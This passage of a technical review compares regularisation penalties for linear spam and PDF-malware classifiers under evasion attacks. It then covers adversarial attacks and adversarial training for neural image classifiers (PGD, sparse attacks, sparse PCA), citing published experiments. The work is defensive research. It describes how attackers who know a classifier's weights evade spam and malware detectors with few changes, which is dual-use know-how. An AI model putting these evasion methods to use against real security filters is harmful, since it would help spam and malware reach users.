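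But the attacker in the theorem can disturb every feature at once, each up to an independent limit. This is a dense attack, and the theorem is consistent with the rule that the penalty should be the dual of the norm that limits the attack. It does not justify using an ℓ1 penalty against an attacker who has to concentrate on a few features.

The limit on the attacker's total change in the game comes from the same theorem. With d features and n training inputs, the limit is dλ/√n, where λ is the strength of the ℓ1 penalty that works best in cross-validation on mail in chronological order. Wang derives this formula by assuming that the attacker shifts every feature by the same amount, which is the densest attack possible, although the game uses the limit for sparse attacks. The limit worked reasonably well in practice, since the average F-measure in the game with two ℓ1 penalties rose from 0.955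 without an attack to 0.960 when the total change was about 1.1 times the limit, and then fell slightly.

### An attacker who doesn't know the weights

Wang also argues that if w and α are both mostly zeros, there is a good chance that no feature is non-zero in both. The change in score, w·α, is then zero, so the attack has no effect.

That argument holds for an attacker who picks features without looking at the weights. It doesn't apply to Wang's own game, where the attacker knows the weights and will pick a feature whose weight isn't zero.

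It does apply to the thesis's direct comparison of ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties under attack. The test used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, most of them word frequencies. The simulated attacker picked 20% of the features at random, lowered those with positive weights by a fraction δ of their value, and raised those with negative weights by the same fraction. The two classifiers performed about equally well before the attack. As δ grew from 0 to 40%, the ℓ1 classifier got worse much more slowly.

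This attacker knows which way to move each feature but not which features matter. For non-negative features such as word frequencies, the average fall in the score is

0.2·δ·Σⱼ |wⱼ|xⱼ

The sum is a weighted ℓ1 norm of the weights, so it makes sense that an ℓ1 penalty helps. A sparse attack that changes a random fifth of the features shifts the score, on average, as much as a dense attack that changes every feature by a fifth as much.

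Which of the two classifiers from the start of the section is safer depends on whether the attacker knows the weights. Suppose the features can take any value and an attacker who doesn't know the weights lowers one randomly chosen feature by 4 units. The classifier with weights (4, 0, 0, 0) fails only if the attacker picks the first feature, which has a probability of 1/4. The classifier with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) always fails, because lowering any feature by 4 units brings its score to zero. The concentrated weights are therefore much safer against this attacker. Against an attacker who knows the weights, the evenly spread weights are safer, because evading the first classifier takes only one unit of change and evading the second takes four.

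### Earlier evidence for even weights

The idea of spreading the weights is older than either recommendation. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, observed that spammers can often guess which words give them away. If a filter relies heavily on a few such words, spammers can evade it by changing only those words. Spreading the weight more evenly forces them to change more words, though it may make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

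One method trains several linear classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and averages their weights. When a subset lacks the most informative words, training has to give more weight to the remaining words.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested this method and bagging, a related method that trains each classifier on a random resample of the emails instead. They used 20,000 emails from TREC 2007 for training and the next 20,000 for testing, with 20,000 Boolean word features. Their simulated spammer knew the weights and changed the words that would lower the score most.

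Bagging made the filters more robust in every case. It also made their weights slightly more even. On a scale where 0 means one feature has all the weight and 1 means all weights are equal, logistic regression rose from 0.31 to at most 0.35 and the SVM from 0.23 to at most 0.27. The bagged filters were also slightly more accurate on unattacked mail.

Random subsets of features gave weaker results. They helped logistic regression a little when Biggio and colleagues combined at least 10 classifiers, but they never made the SVM more robust, although its weights sometimes became slightly more even. In most of the tests, classifiers with more even weights were also more robust, but even weights did not guarantee robustness.

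In the same study, a spammer who knew the weights needed fewer than 20 word changes per email to reduce the performance of the logistic regression filters by about a fifth, whereas a spammer with poorer knowledge of the weights needed more than 60. Biggio and colleagues also mention that SpamAssassin's developers adjust its automatically learned weights by hand because they don't consider them reliable enough.

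### Five penalties under attack

Demontis and colleagues compared penalties more directly. They combined the hinge loss with five regularisers:

- the squared ℓ2 norm, as in the standard SVM
- the ℓ∞ norm
- the ℓ1 norm
- the elastic net, a mixture of the ℓ1 norm and the squared ℓ2 norm
- a new octagonal norm, a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms

They tested these on the 200-word spam filter and the PDF malware detector, which counts 114 keywords. They drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples at random from each dataset, trained on half, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

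To describe the weights they used two measures. Sparsity S is the share of weights that are exactly zero. Evenness E compares the average absolute weight with the largest:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d·‖w‖∞)

The weights (4, 0, 0, 0) have a sparsity S of 0.75 and an evenness E of 0.25, while (1, 1, 1, 1) has an S of 0 and an E of 1. Greater sparsity lowers the maximum evenness, because E can never exceed 1 − S. A classifier with 90% of its weights at zero therefore has an evenness of at most 0.1.

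Demontis and colleagues nevertheless wanted some of both, since zeros save memory and computing time. They chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation, maximising

AUC + αE + βS

where AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarises how well the classifier separates the two classes over all possible thresholds. Both α and β were 0.1 for the PDF files. For spam they raised α to 0.2 to favour security. When α equals β, the last two terms are at their maximum whenever all the non-zero weights have the same size, no matter how many there are.

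The attacker knew each classifier perfectly and could make a limited number of changes to each malicious sample. For spam, a change meant adding or removing a word. For PDF files, it meant adding a keyword, up to the highest count seen in training. Demontis and colleagues measured performance at thresholds that wrongly flag at most 10% of legitimate samples.

In both applications, the ℓ∞ classifier was the most secure of the five as the number of changes grew. The researchers expected this because the ℓ∞ norm is the dual of the attacker's ℓ1 cost, and they describe its advantage over the standard SVM as potentially drastic. The result is also evidence against the recommendation to use ℓ1 regularisation, since both tests included an ℓ1 classifier.

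The PDF test showed a weakness in the evenness measure. The octagonal classifier was more secure than the standard SVM even though its weights were less even. The measure treats positive and negative weights alike, but an attacker who can only add keywords can lower the score only through negative weights. The weights (4, −1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, −4) both have an evenness of 0.44, yet an added keyword lowers the first classifier's score by at most 1 and the second's by up to 4.

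There is much less evidence about dense attacks. Demontis and colleagues considered only sparse attacks realistic for spam and PDF files, so they tried dense ones only on handwritten digits, with nines as the malicious class and eights as the legitimate one. They show a single nine, attacked under an ℓ1 limit and under an ℓ2 limit, with the scores from each of the five classifiers. The ℓ∞ and octagonal classifiers did better against the sparse attack, while the standard SVM and the elastic net did better against the dense one. This fits the theory, but the result comes from one image, and they report no error rates under dense attack.

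The experiments also didn't include an attack with an ℓ∞ limit, the only one of the three for which theory recommends an ℓ1 penalty. They therefore provide little evidence about when that penalty is the right choice.

### The octagonal compromise

An ℓ∞ penalty has a practical drawback, which is that it leaves few weights at zero. Once one weight has reached size 1, raising any other weight to 1 does not increase the penalty, so even a nearly useless feature can get a substantial weight. The octagonal regulariser puts a price on this:

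(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1. The name comes from the case of two features, where the weights with a penalty of exactly 1 form an octagon. With ρ = 0.5, three sets of weights that would all have an ℓ1 penalty of 4 compare as follows:

| Weights | Octagonal penalty | Smallest ℓ1 attack on a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 4 |

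The penalty still favours even weights. But each unit of weight on an additional feature now adds at least 0.5 to the penalty, so a feature that reduces the training loss by less than this per unit gets no weight. A larger ρ gives more security against sparse attacks but fewer zero weights.

Through its dual norm, the octagonal regulariser corresponds to an attacker who can move every feature by up to 1 − ρ and then distribute a further ρ units of change freely. The penalty equals the largest score change this attacker can cause, so it defends against a mixture of dense ℓ∞ and sparse ℓ1 attacks. This may suit a designer who doesn't know which to expect.

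In the spam and PDF tests, the octagonal classifier was reasonably secure and had many more zero weights than the ℓ∞ classifier. Demontis and colleagues suggest keeping the standard SVM if dense attacks are more likely, or using the elastic net if sparse weights are also needed.

### Where the disagreement comes from

One difference between the two groups' attacker models is that Wang's penalises each change, while Demontis and colleagues limit the total change. Under an ℓ1 cost, both attackers still start with the feature that has the largest weight. The penalty gives the designer another reason to spread the weights. Suppose the loss is logistic, every spam message scores 4, and λ, the penalty per unit of change in Wang's attacker objective, is 2. Against the weights (4, 0, 0, 0), the first small change reduces the attacker's loss by about 3.9 per unit, which exceeds the penalty, so the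 attacker makes it. Against (1, 1, 1, 1), it reduces the loss by less than 1 per unit, so the attacker does nothing.

Wang's attacker applies one shift to all spam, but this also makes little difference. If features can take any value, a sparse attacker would choose the same feature for every message anyway, the one with the largest weight. A single shift is less realistic with Boolean features, because a spammer can't delete a word from a message that doesn't contain it, but this is no reason to prefer zero weights either.

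The order of moves matters more. In Wang's game, the designer retrains after seeing the attack. By then, a sparse attack has ruined only a few features, and an ℓ1 penalty is a good way to drop them and keep the rest. In the tests by Demontis and colleagues, the attacker moves after training and targets whichever feature then has the largest weight. Dropping the previously attacked features doesn't protect against this, and it leaves the remaining ones with more weight. Tong and colleagues' detector, which an ℓ1 penalty had cut down to eight features, had this problem, and they evaded it easily.

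The two groups differ most in what they measured. Wang's main results, like Brückner and Scheffer's, show how well a filter copes with gradual change in real mail, whereas Demontis and colleagues measured how well it copes with an attacker who knows its weights and uses them to choose every change. A filter that does well on one test can do badly on the other.

Even on later mail, an ℓ1 penalty isn't always the better choice. In a separate chapter, Wang advises against it when every feature is only weakly informative, because it tends to discard features that would be useful in combination. The ℓ1 solution can also be unstable. If two features are identical, the penalty is the same whichever one carries the weight, so adding or removing a single training input can move the whole weight from one to the other.

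The evidence favours even weights, and therefore an ℓ∞ or octagonal penalty, against a sparse attacker who knows the weights. An ℓ1 penalty makes more sense if the attacker chooses features blindly or if the designer can retrain after each attack. Wang did not try an ℓ∞ penalty in the game, and Demontis and colleagues did not test their classifiers on later mail, so neither study shows whether even weights would also hold up better over time. Even weights also help only if each additional change makes the attack harder, and additional changes hardly did so when Pierazzi and colleagues attacked an Android malware detector with evenly spread weights.

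## The same assumption in neural networks

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually let the attacker change every pixel, as in a dense feature attack. But instead of putting a price on each change, they set a hard limit. An attack on the image x is a point x + δ that the classifier gets wrong, with

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a claim of robustness must specify both the norm and the radius ε, which define the set of allowed perturbations, called a norm ball. As with any budget, the attacker can make changes inside the ball without penalty.

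Many tests use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 features. The next table shows what three common limits allow, measured in brightness levels from 0 to 255.

| Limit (brightness scaled to 0–1) | Equal change to all 3,072 values | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ size of 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels |
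| ℓ2 size of 0.5 | 2.3 levels | 127 levels |
| ℓ1 size of 12 | 1 level | 255 levels |

None of these balls contains another. An attack that moves every value by 8 levels has an ℓ2 size of 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of 96, both far over their limits. An attack that turns one value from black to white exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. Robustness under one limit therefore does not guarantee robustness under the others.

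### From a formula to a gradient step

A linear classifier's weights describe how its score responds to changes at every input. A neural network has no such fixed weights, but at each input its score has a gradient, the list of rates at which the score changes with each feature. Close to x,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

The gradient ∇g(x) replaces w, and the attacks on linear classifiers carry over as local approximations. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the score. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker changes the features in proportion to the gradient. For a small ε, the score falls by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method is the ℓ∞ version of this step, but it uses the gradient of the loss instead of the score.

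Further from x, the approximation can fail. Take a very small network with the score

g(x) = 4·max(0, x₁) + 3·x₂

At the input (1, 2), the score is 10 and the gradient is (4, 3). An ℓ1 attack based on the linear formula would lower the first feature by 2.5. But the first term stops falling when x₁ reaches zero, so the score only drops to 6. The gradient there is (0, 3), so the attacker also has to lower the second feature by 2, for a total change of 4.5. The smallest successful attack lowers the first feature by 1 and the second by 2, for a total change of 3.

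An attacker can reduce this waste by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this and moves the input back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with making PGD the standard test under ℓ∞ limits. They argued that PGD with several random starting points comes close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

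It still isn't an exact best response. Scionis, Melis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) that no formula gives the smallest perturbation that fools a network. The size of any successful attack, such as 4.5 in the example, is an upper bound. A lower bound requires knowing how steep the score can get anywhere. In the example, no rate of change exceeds 4, so a successful ℓ1 attack must have size at least 10/4 = 2.5. For large networks, the two bounds can be far apart.

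A weak attack can therefore make a weak defence look strong. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers* describes how Croce and Hein tested 49 published defences with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight.

### Training with an approximate best response

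Adversarial training of a network with weights θ aims to solve

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

This is a zero-sum game with the designer as the leader. Vorobeychik describes the usual procedure, which alternates between attacking some of the training images and updating the weights on the attacked versions. Madry and colleagues' 2018 paper used this procedure with PGD as the attack, and many later papers followed its approach.

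If the attack is the worst one for the current weights, a small update on the attacked images follows the slope of the worst-case loss, so the procedure optimizes the leader's objective. Complete retraining on the last attack doesn't do this, and can cycle even with a linear classifier.

Adversarial training depends on the quality of the attack. Computing only one gradient step per update saves a lot of time, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly becomes perfectly robust to the one-step attack while losing all robustness to attacks with several steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) describe this problem under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*.

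The link with regularisation is also weaker, because an attacker with a fixed limit no longer lowers every margin by the same amount. In the small network above, an ℓ∞ attack with a small ε lowers the score by 7ε where x₁ is positive but by only 3ε where x₁ is negative, so no single penalty on the weights equals both reductions.

Weight norms still appear in upper bounds. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a bound for a network's error on new data under an ℓ2 attack. The bound grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most its weights can stretch an input. *S2O* adds a penalty on correlated weights to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.8% to 55.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 82.4% to 83.7%.

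Much larger networks do better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) surveyed RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, using entries up to 2024. The most robust of 98 CIFAR-10 models under the 8/255 limit classified 75.3% of images correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. The average under attack was 53.4%. The best ordinary classifier got 99.5% of unaltered images right, about 6 points more than the most robust model.

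### Do dense defences stop sparse attacks?

Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard gave an early and mostly negative answer in *SparseFool* (2019). Their attack finds a nearby point on the network's decision boundary and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the pixel value with the largest weight, moving on to the next one if that value reaches its limit. Because the boundary is flat only locally, the attack often has to repeat the procedure from the new point.

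Against an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the attack changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels, or 13 out of 1,024. Against a network adversarially trained with ℓ∞ attacks, the median was 2.44%, or 25 pixels. Modas and colleagues consider this only a slight improvement. Both figures are upper bounds on the number of pixels an attack needs to change, and the first is well above the minimum. A much slower search, which they ran on 100 images, fooled the ordinary network by changing about two pixels.

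*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks on adversarially trained networks were generally less sparse, meaning that they changed more pixels. It concluded, more optimistically, that the training helps particularly against sparse perturbations. But a designer can't tell from the sparsity of attacks how many images the network will still classify correctly under a given limit.

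Scionis and colleagues measured this directly by running combinations of strong attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 models, using 1,000 images for each test. The next table gives the accuracy of six models under the three limits from the start of this section. The last column covers attacks that minimise the number of changed values. It summarises accuracy across all attack sizes, as a percentage of the score of an ideal model that matched the most robust of the 20 on every image.

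| Attack used in training | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit | ℓ∞ limit | Score against sparse attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ResNet-18 network | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% | 23.5 |
| ℓ2, ResNet-18 network | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 50.1 |
| ℓ∞, a more robust model | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 37.4 |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 63.4 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 64.6 |
| Up to 120 changed pixels | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% | 72.2 |

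The two ResNet-18 networks are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and come from the same earlier paper. The network trained against ℓ2 attacks scored about twice as high against sparse attacks, but was 13 points less accurate under the ℓ∞ limit. The choice of norm therefore matters a good deal even when both training attacks are dense.

Training against sparse attacks also fails to protect against ℓ∞ attacks. The model trained this way had the highest score against sparse attacks but got every image wrong under the ℓ∞ limit.

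The dual norms predict a similar pattern for linear classifiers. Training against an ℓ∞ attack favours concentrated weights, which an ℓ1 attacker can exploit. But Scionis and colleagues didn't examine the gradients of the neural networks, so the cause may be different there.

Their results on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, are less consistent. All ten ImageNet models had been trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet their accuracy under an ℓ1 limit of 40 ranged from 1.9% to 40.7%. The best of them had 51.3% accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. Another had 39.6% under the ℓ∞ limit but only 3.2% under the ℓ1 limit. Some dense defences evidently transfer to ℓ1 attacks, but the models differ in too many ways to say why.

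### An ℓ1 limit doesn't make an attack sparse

The ℓ1 results are also an imperfect guide to sparse attacks. Against a linear classifier, an ℓ1 attacker puts as much of the budget as possible into the feature with the largest weight. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks on networks need this concentration. They kept the ℓ1 limit and also capped the change to any single value.

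In 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, capping the change to each value at 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success. The largest change to a single value typically fell by 80%, and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled. In one CIFAR-100 test, the ℓ1 limit was 4 and the cap was 2/255, so an attack that used its whole budget had to change at least 510 of the 3,072 values. The capped attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.4% without the cap. A cap only removes options, so the small increase must come from an imperfect search. The cap's effect on attack success varied more among adversarially trained networks.

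A linear classifier with many weights of nearly equal size would behave in much the same way, since an attacker loses little by spreading the changes across features. An ℓ1 limit restricts only the total change, so whether the best attack is sparse depends on the classifier. Guaranteeing a sparse attack requires limiting the number of changed features directly.

### Training for other attackers

Adversarial training doesn't require a dense attack. Vorobeychik notes that the attacked examples can come from any source, even a model of how human attackers behave. But training against a limit on the number of changed pixels is harder. If two perturbations each change one pixel, their average usually changes two, so the set of allowed attacks is not convex and the usual gradient methods work less well. Zhong and colleagues also show that the training loss is much less smooth than with the other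 limits. A small update to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the best target.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with attacks that changed up to 20 pixels. Simple training with a one-step attack produced no robustness. The best network trained with a 20-step attack had 65.5% accuracy on attacked images and 82.2% on unaltered ones. To smooth the loss, they combined the losses on clean and attacked images and used soft labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes. With these changes, one-step training reached 63.0% accuracy on attacked images and took 50 minutes instead of more than five hours.

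A designer who doesn't know which attack to expect can train against several. Jin and colleagues report union accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network withstands the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on it. These are their best results on CIFAR-10, from adding their penalty to an earlier method:

| Limits (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
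| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

In both rows, the union accuracy is almost the same as the lowest of the three separate accuracies, so the attacks mostly succeed on the same images. Ordinary ℓ∞ training of the same type of network gave 47.1% accuracy under the 8/255 limit and 82.4% on unaltered images. With training against all three norms, accuracy was about 4 points lower under the ℓ∞ attack and more than 7 points lower on unaltered images, although other details of the training also differed. The penalty raised union accuracy by less than one point in each row.

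### Sparse projections

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, tried to make a network more robust without adversarial training. They first reduced each image to between 100 and 200 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the pixels with weighted combinations of them that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Ordinary PCA generally gives every pixel some weight in every combination, while sparse PCA sets most of these weights to zero. For handwritten digits, they kept about 5% of the weights, so each combination used about 39 of the 784 pixels.

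Their theory starts with a linear classifier that has weights u on the combinations. If the matrix W contains the weights of the combinations, the classifier's weights on the original pixels are Wᵀu. The dual-norm formula then guarantees that the classification stays the same if the margin exceeds

- ε‖Wᵀu‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attack
- ε‖Wᵀu‖₂ for an ℓ2 attack

Steunou and colleagues argue that zeros in W shrink both norms. When the projection feeds into a neural network instead of a linear classifier, they can only give an upper bound on the attack's effect. This bound is the product of ε, a norm of W and the network's Lipschitz constant.

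The argument is much stronger for ℓ∞ attacks than for ℓ2 attacks. If a combination weights all 784 pixels equally and has Euclidean length 1, its absolute weights add up to 28. If it weights only 39 pixels equally and has the same length, they add up to about 6.2. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 can therefore move the first combination by 2.8 and the second by only 0.62, while an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 moves either by at most 0.1. Sparsity alone also doesn't reduce the spectral norm of W. Ordinary PCA uses perpendicular combinations of length 1, which already give the smallest spectral norm possible at that length. Sparse combinations need not be perpendicular, so their spectral norm can be larger.

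In the experiments, a small network with two hidden layers classified the reduced images. On handwritten digits, a one-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, while accuracy with sparse PCA stayed above 95%. At size 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The gap was wider for multi-step attacks. The network also did better with sparse PCA when distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs in greyscale CIFAR-10 images, though accuracy was lower overall.

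Sparse PCA also had an advantage under ℓ2 attacks, mainly for larger attacks on the digits. Sparsity doesn't by itself shrink the ℓ2 bound, so this advantage needs another explanation, such as larger margins. The advantage was slight under an attack that uses only the network's output probabilities.

All these attacks had ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limits. But in the same example, a sparse attacker would have more effect on the 39-pixel combination, because changing one pixel from black to white moves it by 0.16 and moves the 784-pixel combination by only 0.036. The complete network may be less exposed than this suggests, since 100 combinations of 39 pixels each could together cover the whole image. Steunou and colleagues did not test the network against sparse attacks.
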